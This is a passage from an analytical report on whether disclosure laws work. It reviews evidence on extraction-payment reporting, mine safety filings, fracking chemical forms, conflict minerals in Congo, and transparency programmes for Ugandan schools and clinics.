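The third rule is weaker than the European one. It defines a project by the type of resource, the method of extraction, and the province or state, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. All of a company's oil wells in one province can therefore count as one project. The rule exempts smaller companies and lets companies leave out payments that a foreign law or an older contract forbids them to publish. *Reminder for Resource Extraction Issuers* (Tucker and Holmes, 2025) explains that in a joint venture that no company controls, the operator reports all the payments, and the other partners report only what they pay to governments directly. Exxon and Chevron own shares in a pipeline consortium that pays hundreds of millions of dollars to the Russian authorities, but ICIJ found no payments to Russia in either company's first report.

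The first reports still contained a good deal of information. Exxon, Chevron and ConocoPhillips together paid foreign governments more than $42 billion in 2023, according to Reuters' *Big US oil companies reveal massive payments to foreign governments* (2024). Exxon's largest payment was $7.4 billion to the United Arab Emirates. Chevron gave only one total for each country, about as much detail as an EITI report provides.

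The rule was still in force in 2026, with reports on the previous calendar year due on 28 September, but its future is doubtful. A discussion draft in the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) would repeal Section 1504. A separate bill, described in a House Financial Services Committee memo (2026), would repeal the conflict minerals provision. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2026) calls the SEC's current agenda of 38 possible rules broadly deregulatory.

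### Higher payments and lower investment

Norway's law applied from 2014, those of Britain, France and Canada from 2015, and those of almost all other EU countries from 2016 or 2017. Rauter used these dates for a difference-in-differences study. The companies' new reports could not tell him what they had paid before the laws, so he took the figures from the EITI reports of 13 host countries, which list what each company paid in each year from 2010 to 2016. This gave him 769 observations, each for one company in one country in one year. Leaving aside his controls, he estimated:

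ln(1 + P) = β × D

P is the company's payments to the host government as a percentage of its total assets, and D is 1 once the company has to report and 0 before that. The controls remove anything that affected every company in a host country in a given year, price changes for each type of resource, and permanent differences between companies. Rauter estimated β at 0.114, which corresponds to a rise in P of about 12 percent. With the usual margin of error, the range is about 4 to 21 percent.

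The 12 percent is the rise in 1 + P, not in P. A company that had paid 3 percent of its assets, the average in the data, would go to about 3.5 percent, a rise of 16 percent. One that had paid 1 percent would go to 1.24 percent, a rise of 24 percent. Rauter reports that the increase also appears without the logarithm, so its direction is fairly secure, but its size depends on the form of the equation.

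Oil prices collapsed during the same years, and European companies may have reacted differently from American or Chinese ones. Rauter allowed for this by letting payments in each year differ between companies that ever came under the laws and those that never did. The estimate therefore comes from comparing companies that had to report early with those that had to report later. Payments by disclosing and non-disclosing companies had also moved similarly before the laws. However, the data end in 2016, so they don't show whether companies kept paying more after the first two or three years.

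Rauter also found that companies under the laws cut new investment by 0.78 percentage points of their assets in each host country, or 28 percent of average investment, relative to companies that did not report. Governments choose when to pass a law, so something else in those countries might have caused the cut. Rauter therefore compared companies within the same home country, where some had to report earlier because their financial years ended earlier and smaller private companies never had to. Investment by companies that had to report fell in this comparison too.

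The 28 percent is the gap between companies that had to report and companies that didn't, and part of it may come from increased investment by the second group. Suppose two companies each invest $100 million in a country and only one has to report. It cuts its investment to $86 million, and its competitor takes over the abandoned projects and invests $114 million. The gap is $28 million, but the country still receives $200 million. Something like this seems to have happened, since Rauter found that competitors not covered by the laws increased their investment.

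The same shift appeared in African oil and gas licences. In 36 auctions in eight countries, companies under the laws became ten percentage points less likely to bid for a given block, an area where the winner may drill. They also won fewer licences, though this result is significant only at the lenient 10 percent level. The average chance of a company bidding was only about 5 percent across all the data, so a ten-point drop is possible only if companies under the laws had bid far more often than the rest. This makes the size of the drop less believable than the drop itself.

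Rauter examined production in 119 blocks in Angola, Ghana, Nigeria and Tunisia. When a licence moved to a company that did not report, output per well fell by 3.46 percentage points and total output from the block fell by 3.53 points, relative to licences that moved to companies that did report. Before the laws, the companies that would have to report got more oil or gas from each well, so it makes sense that replacing them would lower output.

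This is the weakest of his main results. In the summary statistics, companies not covered by the laws had taken over licences in only about 1 percent of the 2,332 quarterly observations, or roughly two dozen. The figure of 3.46 also comes from multiplying the estimate, −0.096, by the average share of a block that the new companies acquired, 36 percent. But the equation uses the logarithm of that share, so −0.096 describes the effect of a one percent increase in the share, not of a company arriving and taking 36 percent of a block.

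### Why companies paid more

Rauter thinks that companies feared for their reputation. Once their payments were public, low figures could make a company look exploitative, and customers, investors or employees might then punish it. If so, the companies with the most to fear should have raised their payments most. He tested this in four ways:

| Group expected to respond more | Its rise in payments | Rise among the rest | Chance of so large a difference if both responded alike |
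|---|---|---|---|
| Targets of an earlier shaming campaign | 22% | 5% | 7% |
| Companies in the news most often | 21% | 5% | 3% |
| Operations in very corrupt countries | 32% | 9% | 2% |
| Companies with more bribery-prone payments | 21% | 3% | 6% |

The percentages are approximate for the same reason as the 12 percent. Bribery-prone payments are those that local officials can influence, such as royalties, licence fees and bonuses, unlike corporate income tax, which the tax code sets. Investment also fell more among companies targeted by campaigns and in very corrupt countries.

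All four results are in the same direction, although two of the differences are only weakly significant. Companies that attract campaigns and press coverage also tend to be large, and large companies may differ in other ways, such as having more lawyers. Rauter also could not observe bribes, so a company may have stopped bribing an official and therefore lost a discount on its royalties, or it may never have bribed anyone and paid more to avoid criticism. Either way, companies seem to have acted because they expected someone to read the reports. The effect depended on campaign groups and newspapers that could put pressure on them, and where these were weak, the rise in payments was too small to distinguish from zero.

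### What the host country gained

Higher payments bring the host country more money now, but lower investment leaves it fewer projects to tax later. Suppose a company pays a government $100 million a year and invests enough in new projects each year to add $20 million to its annual payments from the following year. A disclosure law makes it pay 10 percent more on every project. Researchers also find a gap of 30 percentage points between its investment and that of a same-sized competitor that does not have to report.

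The gap could arise in two ways. If the company invests 30 percent less and nobody takes the projects it drops, its new projects add $14 million a year at the old rate, or $15.4 million at the higher rate, instead of $20 million. If the company invests 15 percent less and the competitor takes the dropped projects, pays the old rate and extracts 5 percent less, new projects add $18.7 million from the company and about $2.9 million from the competitor, or $21.6 million in total.

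| Year | Change in the government's revenue if nobody takes the dropped projects | Change if the competitor takes them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +$10 million | +$10 million |
| 3 | +$1 million | +$13 million |
| 4 | −$4 million | +$15 million |
| 6 | −$13 million | +$18 million |

In the first case the government gains for three years and then loses more every year, while in the second its gain keeps growing. A researcher who measured only the gap in investment would get the same result in both cases. Rauter's evidence favours something like the second case, because competitors invested more and the total number of bids at African auctions did not fall. But he could not measure the effect on a whole economy, since his method removes any change that affects a whole country. The trade-off is probably sharpest in very corrupt countries, where he found both the largest rise in payments and the largest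 fall in investment.

His method also misses some benefits. A host government might learn from the reports that it has been charging too little and raise royalty rates for every company, including those that do not report. A comparison between companies would not detect that gain. ICIJ cites an officer of the Natural Resource Governance Institute, which promotes transparency, who said that payment data influenced Ghana's lawmakers when they changed royalty rates and capital gains tax rules in 2016, and that this raised revenue. This is an advocate's account of one country, and Ghana's lawmakers had other reasons to want more revenue.

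More money for a treasury also does not guarantee more money for citizens, because officials can steal or waste a larger royalty as easily as a smaller one. The European Commission reviewed its directives in 2021 and said it was too early to see significant changes in government accountability. The OECD reports that civil society groups had by then used the figures to question governments and companies.

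### What share prices can show

Other researchers looked at how investors reacted when governments announced the laws. If a share normally moves with the market but falls 3 percent on a day when the market falls 1 percent, it has an "abnormal return" of −2 percent, which researchers attribute to news about the company. According to Rauter's summary, Johannesen and Larsen's *The Power of Financial Transparency* (2016), Hombach and Sellhorn's *Firm Value Effects of Targeted Disclosure Regulation* (2019) and a 2020 paper by Healy and Serafeim all found negative abnormal returns for oil, gas and mining companies around announcements in Europe and the United States. Rauter himself estimates that companies lost 2.8 percent of their value around events that made the European and Canadian laws more likely, or about $1.6 billion for the average company in his sample.

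Compliance costs are too small to explain such a loss. The French company Total later estimated that complying with the European directives cost it about $200,000 a year. The SEC estimated that its first rule would initially cost 1,100 companies a total of $1 billion, or less than $1 million each on average. Investors must have expected larger costs, such as higher payments, lost licences or a damaged reputation. This is evidence against the view that disclosure has no real consequences, because investors who expected nobody to read the reports would have had little reason to sell. The industry's decade of lobbying against Section 1504 suggests the same.

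A fall in share prices does not show whether a law did any good, though. If investors expect a company to lose $1 billion, its share price would fall by the same amount whether it will pay that money in royalties it used to avoid or lose it because a less efficient competitor gets its oil fields. In the first case the host country gains what shareholders lose, while in the second it may lose as well. Share prices also reflect forecasts, which can be wrong, and other industry news can move them on the same day. They are therefore weak evidence about conduct and no evidence about harm. Rauter's payment data are more informative because they show what companies did.

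### Did uneven coverage do the damage?

Rauter concludes that the loss of investment and output came from the laws covering only some competitors, not from disclosure itself. This fits his findings that companies outside the laws expanded as those under them cut back, and that other bidders replaced the ones who stayed away from auctions. Total, which had given such a low figure for its paperwork costs, wrote to the SEC in February 2020 that the difference in rules put European companies at a disadvantage.

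But Rauter never observed an industry in which everyone had to report, so he could not test the claim directly. The claim also conflicts with part of his explanation for the fall in investment, that higher payments make some projects unprofitable. Suppose a project would earn a company $5 million, but the company would have to pay the government $8 million more to avoid looking exploitative. If the law covers only some companies, an exempt company takes the project. If every company must report and faces the same pressure, nobody takes it unless the government accepts less. Equal coverage would stop licences from moving to less productive companies, but it could leave total investment lower than uneven coverage does. AI laws that cover only some developers might cause a similar shift to less productive companies.

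The same rules would also put more pressure on some companies than on others. Companies that had never been the target of a shaming campaign raised their payments by only about 5 percent, which was not statistically significant. A state-owned company whose home country controls the press might publish its figures and carry on as before, which would still leave its competitors at a disadvantage even though the law covered everyone.

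The American rule offers a partial test of whether uneven coverage caused the harm. If it did, European companies should have recovered some ground after their American competitors began reporting in 2024, though a recovery would be hard to detect because the American rule requires less detail. The cancelled 2016 rule would have been a clearer test. According to WRI's *Congress and Trump Gut Disclosure Rules for Fossil Fuel Foreign Payments*, it would have covered foreign companies that report to the SEC, such as China's CNOOC and Brazil's Petrobras, and together with the European and Canadian laws it would have reached essentially all major oil companies. The American Petroleum Institute had argued that the rule would put American companies at a disadvantage. Rauter's results suggest that a company does suffer when it has to report and its competitors do not, but cancelling the rule kept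 European and Canadian companies in that position for another seven years.

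## Did disclosure reduce injuries, pollution or violence?

Rauter measured what companies paid, not whether anyone benefited. Researchers have measured harm more directly under three other American disclosure rules, so these cases are the closest to the risks that AI disclosure is supposed to lower. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which also contains the payment rule in Section 1504, required mine owners to include their safety records in financial reports and manufacturers to report whether they used minerals linked to the wars in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The third rule is a set of state laws on fracking. Injuries fell under the mining rule and water pollution fell under the fracking laws. Violence in Congo did not fall, and it probably spread around gold mines.

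### Mine safety records in financial reports

The Mine Safety and Health Administration, a federal agency, inspects American mines and cites the owners for violations. Its records were already public when Section 1503 of the Dodd-Frank Act took effect in August 2010 and required every mine owner that reports to the SEC to repeat the main facts in its financial reports. According to Crowell's *Dodd-Frank Financial Reform Act Imposes New SEC Reporting Requirements*, these include serious violations, closure orders, deaths, penalties and pending cases. The owner must also file a separate notice when inspectors issue an "imminent danger" order.

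*The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners report to the SEC with mines whose owners, mostly private companies, do not. Both groups had the same inspectors and the same public records, but only the SEC-registered owners had to file anything new. The paper found that citations and injuries fell at the mines covered by the rule. Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* reports figures from the working paper, which covered 151 SEC-registered owners. Citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11 percent relative to other mines, and injuries fell by 13 percent. An earlier draft by Christensen and colleagues put both declines at about 11 percent.

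Counting citations per hour matters because inspectors may visit some mines more often than others. If they write 20 citations in 100 hours at a mine one year and 36 in 200 hours the next, the number of citations nearly doubles but the rate falls by a tenth.

Injury counts and citation counts both have weaknesses as measures. Mine operators report injuries themselves, and a company that has to show its safety record to investors has more reason to leave out minor ones. Inspectors write the citations, though, so a company cannot lower that count by failing to report. Labour productivity also fell at the covered mines, which would be expected if miners were spending more time on precautions but surprising if companies had changed only their paperwork.

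The main objection is that SEC-registered companies differ from private ones. In April 2010, four months before the rule took effect, an explosion killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia, owned by the publicly traded company Massey Energy. Comparing covered mines with other mines controls for the disaster's industry-wide effects. But managers of other publicly traded companies may have worried more about a similar disaster than managers of private ones, and they might have improved safety without Section 1503. The 11 to 13 percent fall is small enough that a modest difference of this kind could explain a good part of it.

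Still, investors did respond to the filings. In *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems*, an early draft of the same study, the researchers found that a company's value fell by an average of 0.39 percent when it disclosed an imminent danger order, or $3.9 million for a company worth $1 billion. In the published paper, they also point to changes in mutual fund holdings, and they think the mines most likely became safer because more people became aware of safety problems.

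In terms of the action cycle, the records reached new readers, though they were no more accurate than before and contained nothing new. A fund manager who follows 200 companies is unlikely to search a mine inspectorate's database but does read financial reports. The reports may also have had an effect inside the company. Chief executives must personally certify annual and quarterly reports, so a list of closure orders that once went no further than the safety department now reached them. The study cannot separate these two effects.

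Mining companies' lawyers complained that the filings could mislead these new readers. A lawyers' article from *Coal People*, republished by Mondaq, pointed out that companies must disclose all of the agency's enforcement actions, even though it later reduces or withdraws a substantial proportion of them, so an investor may punish a company for a violation it did not commit. This complaint about accuracy is fair. It helps explain why injuries would fall only because a company that expects to suffer for doubtful citations too has even more reason to avoid giving inspectors an excuse.

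### Fracking and salt in rivers

In hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, a company pumps water, sand and chemicals into a well at high pressure to crack the rock and release oil or gas. In 2005 Congress exempted fracking from the federal drinking water rules on underground injection, unless the company used diesel fuel. Companies therefore did not have to tell the public which chemicals they used. Between 2010 and 2015, as concern about drinking water grew, eighteen states passed their own disclosure rules.

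A company must now file a form for each new well, usually within 30 to 120 days of starting or completing it. The form lists the company, the exact location, the dates of the work, the volume of water, and the name and concentration of each chemical. Most companies file through FracFocus, a public website. Every state lets companies claim that a chemical is a trade secret, though the proof required varies. If a claim succeeds, the company leaves out the chemical's name and registry number but still reports the amount.

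Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2025), in *Internalizing Externalities*, tested whether these rules made rivers cleaner. They tracked four salts (bromide, chloride, barium and strontium) rather than the chemicals listed on the forms. These salts occur at high concentrations in the wastewater that comes back up from a fracked well and, unlike some of the added chemicals, do not break down. Several public agencies had been measuring them for years, so the companies being judged had no control over the data.

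The study covers 154,324 wells in 16 states and 325,351 water measurements from 2006 to 2019. Bonetti and colleagues compared watersheds that had fracking before a state's rule with nearby watersheds that never had any, and measured how the difference changed after the rule took effect. Each watershed is an area that drains to a single outlet, and they average 230 square miles. Salt concentrations fell by 14 percent relative to unfracked watersheds in the same state, and by 9 percent relative to closer ones in the same river sub-basin. The declines were statistically significant for chloride, barium and strontium but generally not for bromide, which the agencies had measured less often.

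The smaller figure is probably too low, because some of the comparison watersheds lie downstream of fracked ones. For example, if better practice cut the salt in a fracked watershed by 16 percent, and the cleaner water cut the salt in the unfracked watershed below it by 4 percent, subtracting one change from the other would give an improvement of only 12 percent. When Bonetti and colleagues used only comparison watersheds on higher ground, the estimates from both methods rose to about 17 percent.

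Several checks suggest that companies handled their wastewater better. Salt in rivers normally jumps about three to six months after drilling starts, when a new well brings up most of its wastewater, and this jump was 22 percent smaller after the rules. Spills and leaks became less likely. Fecal bacteria, phosphorus and dissolved oxygen, which fracking wastewater should not affect, showed no consistent change. Salt also did not fall significantly in watersheds that had only conventional wells, which the rules did not cover. Companies started slightly fewer wells, and output per well did not change, so most of the improvement came from cleaner operations.

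Fracking was a young industry and might have become cleaner with experience even without the disclosure rules. The comparison watersheds had no fracking, so they cannot show how the industry would have improved without the rules. The best evidence against this explanation is the timing. Pollution in fracked and unfracked watersheds moved together before each state's rule and diverged in the first two years after it, and the gap then stayed fairly constant. Gradual learning would probably have produced a steadier decline that began earlier. Bonetti and colleagues also found that public pressure, politics and the amount of drilling did not predict which states acted first, and that accounting for new rules on wastewater and drilling barely changed the estimates.

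Bonetti and colleagues argue that the disclosure forms worked by making fracking visible and showing its opponents which company was fracking, where and when. After the rules took effect, local newspapers wrote more about fracking's effects on the environment, anti-fracking groups gained volunteers, and there were more protests. The improvement can't have come mainly from readers studying the chemicals and identifying the polluter. The forms list what a company pumps into the ground, but the most likely cause of the pollution is spills and leaks of wastewater, which no form describes. Even someone who knows the chemicals can rarely prove which company polluted a river.

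The improvement was also larger in these places:

- counties with a local newspaper or a local environmental group;
- counties with more protests and more articles about the dangers of fracking;
- areas where companies with publicly traded shares owned more of the wells.

Salt levels fell further when FracFocus made its data easier to use. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main result, since a county with a newspaper may also be richer or have more attentive officials. They are consistent with Rauter's finding that companies with the most to fear from campaigners raised their payments most.

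This explanation also suggests that trade-secret claims did less damage than one might expect. Such claims can hide a chemical's name from a doctor treating a sick farm worker or a family testing its well for a particular solvent, but protesters need to know who is drilling and where, which companies cannot keep secret.

The study measured salt, not illness. An earlier paper by the same three researchers found that fracking had raised salt levels in rivers, but that they remained well below the limits for toxicity. The researchers consider the later declines meaningful mainly because small changes in salt can damage river life and because towns draw drinking water from the rivers.

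### What Section 1502 requires

Tin, tungsten, tantalum and gold from eastern Congo have helped to pay for a long conflict among roughly 120 armed groups and the national army. Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act was supposed to cut off that money. The SEC's 2012 rule requires each company that reports to the agency to ask where the four minerals in its products came from. If they may have come from Congo or a neighbouring country, the company must investigate further and publish a report. Companies filed the first reports in 2014.

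A manufacturer of phones or cars usually does not know where its minerals came from. It may have about 1,000 suppliers in many layers, and the metal passes through traders and smelters that mix ore from many places. *Conflict Minerals* (2024), the final report on the law by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined a random sample of 100 of the 1,017 filings made in 2023. It estimated that 94 percent of companies had carried out the further investigation, and that 62 percent of those still could not tell whether their minerals came from the region. Only 15 percent could say whether their minerals had financed armed groups, and all of these said that they had not, so campaigners who read the filings would have found no company that reported financing them.

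The rule also weakened over time. In 2014 an appeals court decided that making companies state that a product had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'" violated their freedom of speech. That statement was the part of the filings shoppers could most easily have understood. In 2017 the SEC's staff said they would not recommend enforcement action against companies that left out the description of their investigation, which some in the industry took to mean that the SEC would not enforce the rule. Filings fell from 1,321 in 2014 to 1,005 in 2022.

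### Violence after the law

Buyers and the Congolese government acted long before the first filing. President Joseph Kabila banned small-scale mining in parts of the east from September 2010 to March 2011. In 2011 two international coalitions of electronics companies stopped buying from smelters that could not prove their minerals were not linked to the conflict. Few smelters could, so many miners faced something close to a boycott.

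GAO compared territories in eastern Congo that were more and less exposed to these events, from July 2004 to December 2022. The exposed territories were under Kabila's ban or had a mine inside the conflict zones on a 2011 US State Department map. GAO found no evidence that the law had reduced violence. In exposed territories with an average number of gold mines, the chance of a violent event in a given month rose by 43 to 95 percent, compared with the average before the law. GAO generally found no such effect where the mines produced tin, tungsten or tantalum. Violence in neighbouring countries did not change in response to the law.

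Rockmore, Rudstein and colleagues (2026), in *The Dodd-Frank Act's Persistent Effect on Violence*, estimated increases around gold mines of 69 percent for violent events and 102 percent for battles. If a territory had violence in 10 months out of 100 before the law, a 69 percent increase would mean violence in about 17. Their analysis and GAO's should count as one piece of evidence, because Rockmore and colleagues work for the federal government, thank the official who signed GAO's report, and use almost the same data and model.

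Earlier studies covering shorter periods had similar results. Parker and Vadheim found that armed conflict became more common in the first two years, although campaigners credited the law with helping to cut armed groups' profits from tin, tungsten and tantalum by 65 percent. Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt (2018) extended the data to 2015 in *More legislation, more violence* and found that battles rose by 44 percent, looting by 51 percent and violence against civilians by 28 percent in territories with an average number of gold mines. GAO cites a 2023 study by Jeffrey Bloem, who found that the probability of conflict roughly doubled through 2016.

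The usual explanation is that armed groups moved to gold mines. Gold is easy to carry and, once melted, hard to trace to a particular mine. Most Congolese gold goes to jewellery markets in the Middle East and Asia, which the American rule does not reach. Armed groups that earned less from tin therefore had good reason to fight over gold. Bloem suggests that lost jobs were another cause. He found 42 to 51 percent fewer workers at the tin, tungsten and tantalum mines in his data, and miners without work are easier to recruit.

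The loss of income did other harm too. In a 2016 study, Dominic Parker, Jeremy Foltz and David Elsea found that more infants died in villages near the mines the law targeted, and linked this to mothers buying less health care. Counts of battles leave out these deaths, so the violence studies may miss a large part of the damage.

### The case that the law did some good

In 2024, Bok Baik and colleagues reported that after companies began to file in 2014, conflict became less likely in territories with an average number of tin, tungsten and tantalum mines, but more likely around gold. Rockmore and colleagues reject the method because Baik's data start in 2010 and contain almost nothing from before the law. They also point out that the conflict database came to depend on one new local source, which supplied 6 percent of the recorded violent events in 2017 and 38 percent in 2018, so violence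 could seem to rise just because it was being counted better.

The estimated effect of a disclosure law on violence can depend on the starting date. Suppose a tin-mining territory had 10 violent events a year before the law, 13 a year during the boycott from 2010 to 2013, and 8 a year from 2014 to 2019. If the comparison starts in 2014, the boycott years are the baseline and violence falls by five events a year. If it starts in 2010, the average is (4 × 13 + 6 × 8) / 10 = 10 events a year, the same as before the law. Both calculations are correct, but the first doesn't count the increase in violence during the boycott, which the law may have caused.

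The SEC also complained that GAO's report blamed the disclosure rule for effects of the Act. GAO answered that companies and governments had acted in expectation of the rule, and that a study starting later would miss this. GAO's earlier start date is better for judging whether Congress should have passed the law. But with that date, the effects of the boycott can't be separated from those of the published reports, so GAO's results are of little use for judging what the filings did by themselves. Rockmore and colleagues saw no jump in violence in 2014, which suggests that the filings changed little.

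Rockmore and colleagues' own results include some evidence in favour of the law. In one version of their model, exposed territories with the fewest and the most tin, tungsten and tantalum mines had less violence than exposed territories with none. They describe these effects as increases in their text, but the estimates in their table are negative, and GAO described the same pattern as a reduction. The evidence is weak because the pattern does not appear in the two middle groups.

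Observers on the ground also reported improvements at tin, tungsten and tantalum mines, where industry schemes put ore from approved mines into tagged bags. In a 2020 survey, households near mines with these schemes reported less interference by undisciplined soldiers, though they did not feel safer. Stoop and colleagues warn that looting per person near these mines may not have fallen. For example, if half of 100 miners left and robberies fell from ten a year to five, each remaining miner would face the same risk.

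Some of the progress was also fragile. United Nations investigators reported that by December 2023 the checks on minerals had collapsed in one territory of North Kivu. GAO's experts doubted that any disclosure rule could have ended a war that also involves land, ethnic hostility and neighbouring armies.

In June 2026 two Republican leaders of the House Financial Services Committee asked President Trump to end, revise or waive the rule. They wrote that companies had spent an estimated $709 million and six million staff hours on compliance, according to Ripon Advance's *Hill, Huizenga call on Trump to help reinforce U.S. access* (2026). Their main concerns were access to minerals and competition with China.

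### Why some companies changed and others left

The three rules asked for very different kinds of information, and applied to companies with very different choices.

| | Mine safety | Fracking | Conflict minerals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had the facts | Government inspectors, in public records | The drilling company | Often nobody; the ore passed through many hands |
| Where the harm was | At a named mine | In nearby rivers | Across a war zone with many causes |
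| Who measured it | Inspectors and mine operators | Public water agencies | Journalists and local monitors |
| Could the company leave? | It could sell the mine | It could drill elsewhere, but only where there was oil or gas | It could buy its metal elsewhere |

The last row probably explains the most. Suppose an electronics company buys $1 million of tin a year, including $50,000 worth from Congo. Buying the Congolese portion elsewhere would cost 2 percent more, or $1,000 a year, while tracing it to a safe mine would cost $30,000. The company will stop buying from Congo. Now suppose a fracking company expects a well to earn $3 million and can prevent spills by spending $100,000 on better tanks and more careful trucking. It will spend the money, because giving up the well would cost thirty times as much. These figures are invented, but for most manufacturers Congolese ore was a small and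 replaceable purchase.

The conflict minerals rule also made companies look better if they left central Africa. A company that stopped buying there could report that none of its minerals came from the region, while one that stayed and bought only from well-run mines had to pay to investigate its minerals and report that they might have come from a war zone. Readers comparing the two filings would probably have preferred the first company, although the second was doing more for Congolese miners. In mining and fracking, by contrast, the easiest way to improve the published record or avoid bad publicity was usually to have fewer accidents.

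Companies can cut back without leaving entirely, though. Rauter found that companies under payment-disclosure laws cut their investment abroad while paying more on the projects they kept. Fracking companies also started slightly fewer wells. A mine owner can escape Section 1503 by selling to a private company, but the same inspectors keep visiting the mine and publishing what they find.

The three cases differ in every row of the table, so comparing them cannot prove which row mattered. Comparisons within each case help a little. In fracking, the same kind of form had more effect where a newspaper or campaign group operated nearby, which supports the idea that local readers matter. In Congo, the worst results came from gold, which was the hardest mineral to trace and mostly went to buyers the law did not cover.

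## Did publishing budgets and performance data improve public spending?

Local newspapers seem to have made the fracking rules more effective, and the best-known success of disclosure in public finance was also a newspaper campaign. In the late 1990s the Ugandan government began publishing in newspapers how much money it sent to schools, and the share that arrived rose from about a fifth to more than four fifths. Donors and campaigners then paid for many programmes that told citizens how their clinics, schools and politicians were performing. Researchers could test some of these programmes more rigorously than the payment-disclosure laws because they could randomly choose which communities took part. The later, larger trials mostly found small effects or none.

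### Uganda's school grants

Uganda paid its primary schools a grant for each pupil for costs other than wages. The money went through district offices, and in the mid-1990s only about 20 cents of every dollar reached a school. After a survey revealed this, the government published its monthly transfers to the districts in newspapers, so a head teacher who had received nothing could see that the money had left the capital.

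Ritva Reinikka and Jakob Svensson (2005), in *Fighting Corruption to Improve Schooling*, reported that the share of the grants that never reached schools fell from 80 percent in 1995 to less than 20 percent in 2001. To separate the campaign's effect from other changes in Uganda, they used the distance from each school to the nearest newspaper outlet. Head teachers close to an outlet knew more about the grant's rules and payment timing. Before the campaign, their schools received no larger a share of their grants than remote schools did, but afterwards their share rose by more.

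Hubbard (2007), in *Putting the Power of Transparency in Context*, objected that other policies and reforms help to explain the fall. For example, Uganda began to abolish primary school fees in 1997, which made school money a much bigger political issue. He also calculated that the real value of the money diverted fell by only 12 percent over six years. The share diverted could fall from 80 to 20 percent over the same period only if the grants grew a great deal. If the grants were worth 100 in 1995, officials took 80 and schools received 20. If officials took 12 percent less in 2001, they took about 70. For that to be 20 percent of the total, the grants must have grown to about 350, which left schools with about 280, fourteen times as much as before.

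How much credit the campaign deserves depends on how much officials would have taken from the larger grants without it. If they would have kept taking 80 percent, they would have taken 280 instead of 70, so something prevented the loss of 210. If they would have taken about 80 whatever the size of the grants, nearly all of the improvement came from the growth of the programme.

The distance comparison only partly separates these explanations. If the share arriving had risen from 20 to 90 percent at schools near an outlet and from 20 to 70 percent at remote ones, the extra 20 points would be good evidence for the campaign, since a national reform should have helped both groups. Even so, schools near outlets tend to be near towns, where other reforms may have worked better. The comparison could not show whether the 50 points that both groups gained came from the other reforms or from news of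 the campaign spreading by word of mouth. Disclosure therefore probably moved money in Uganda, but the fall in the share lost from 80 to 20 percent overstates what it did by itself. Hubbard also suggests that the campaign became less effective over time.

The economists Kuecken and Valfort later checked the original analysis. Their first report was titled *Fighting corruption does improve schooling* (2015), but the journal version is called *Information Reduces Corruption and Improves Enrolment (But Not Schooling)*. It confirms that the campaign reduced the diversion of grants. The rise in enrolment holds up only with an improved measure that Reinikka and Svensson introduced in later work, and the claim that pupils learned more does not hold up.

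### Report cards for Ugandan clinics

Svensson tried a similar idea in health care, this time with a randomised trial. In *Power to the People* (2009), he and Martina Björkman studied 50 rural clinics in Uganda, half of them chosen at random for the programme. Local organisations gave residents and staff a report card on their clinic, helped each group plan improvements, and brought the two together to agree on them. A year later, outpatient visits were 20 percent higher at the clinics in the programme than at the others, and deaths among children under five were about a third lower.

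Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2026) tried to repeat this in a much larger trial, reported in *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?*, and copied the original programme as closely as they could. They followed 187 Ugandan clinics and 7,288 nearby households, and randomly chose which clinics joined the programme. Each report card set the clinic's results beside the district average, with drawings for people who could not read. About 100 residents came to a typical community meeting. Facilitators returned every six months to check whether staff and residents were keeping their promises. The interviewers who collected the data did not know which clinics were in the programme.

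Twenty months after it began, the programme had no detectable effect on how closely citizens watched their clinic, how often they used it, or their children's health. Some of these results are precise enough to exclude the earlier findings. Households near the comparison clinics reported about 15 visits a year, and those near the programme's clinics reported almost exactly the same number. The margin of error rules out an increase of more than about 4 percent, compared with the 20 percent increase that Björkman and Svensson found in clinic records. On a combined measure of children's weight and arm size, Raffler and colleagues can exclude an improvement of more than about 0.05 standard deviations.

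The result for child deaths is less conclusive than they suggest. They say it rules out any meaningful effect, with a limit of 0.026 standard deviations. Their tables also show the same result as a death rate, with roughly 61 deaths per 1,000 children around the other clinics and about 11 fewer around the participating ones. With the usual margin of error, the true difference could be anything from 26 fewer deaths to 5 more. A fall of a third would be about 20 fewer deaths, so this estimate does not exclude the effect Björkman and Svensson reported. A separate analysis, which followed more than 10,000 children month by month, also found no significant effect.

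Staff did treat patients slightly better. The index of treatment quality rose by 0.07 standard deviations, so a household near a participating clinic had about a 53 percent chance of scoring above the average for the other clinics, instead of 50 percent. Patients were also a little more satisfied. The largest improvement was in medicines. Six key drugs were in stock about 73 percent of the time at the other clinics and about 6 percentage points more at participating ones, possibly because staff ordered on time or sold fewer drugs privately. But the improvement in medicines is not statistically significant after a correction for the number of outcomes tested, and the improvement in the quality index is not significant if medicines are left out.

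Raffler and colleagues found no sign that citizens had caused these changes. Residents near participating clinics were, if anything, less confident that they would find out about a lazy health worker. Fewer than one in five households there had heard of the meetings. The researchers doubt that low awareness explains the failure, since 100 well-informed residents should be enough to make trouble for a clinic. They think it mattered more that residents could not punish anybody. Villagers also cannot easily tell whether a clinic lacks medicine because a nurse sold it or because the state never sent it.

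Health officials can punish staff, and the effect on treatment quality nearly doubled where local officials attended the meetings. This is only weak evidence that the threat of punishment mattered, because officials chose which meetings to attend and may have picked places where staff were already trying harder.

### Indonesia and Tanzania

In the Transparency for Development project, researchers including Archon Fung, who had helped to develop the theory of the action cycle, tested a similar programme for pregnant women and newborn babies. Facilitators shared information about local care and helped residents to design their own responses. J-PAL's *Community-Led Transparency and Accountability for Maternal and Child Health* reports samples of 6,001 recent mothers in 200 Indonesian villages and 6,008 in 200 Tanzanian villages. The project team reported in Results for Development's *Bright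 spots in a null RCT* that, on average, the programme did not measurably improve the targeted health outcomes in either country.

A trial with 200 villages is large enough to detect a big improvement. If half of the mothers in the comparison villages use a service, and mothers in the same village are moderately similar (a correlation of 0.1), the margin of error with 30 mothers per village is about five percentage points either way. An estimate of zero would rule out a rise from 50 to 60 percent, but not one from 50 to 53 percent.

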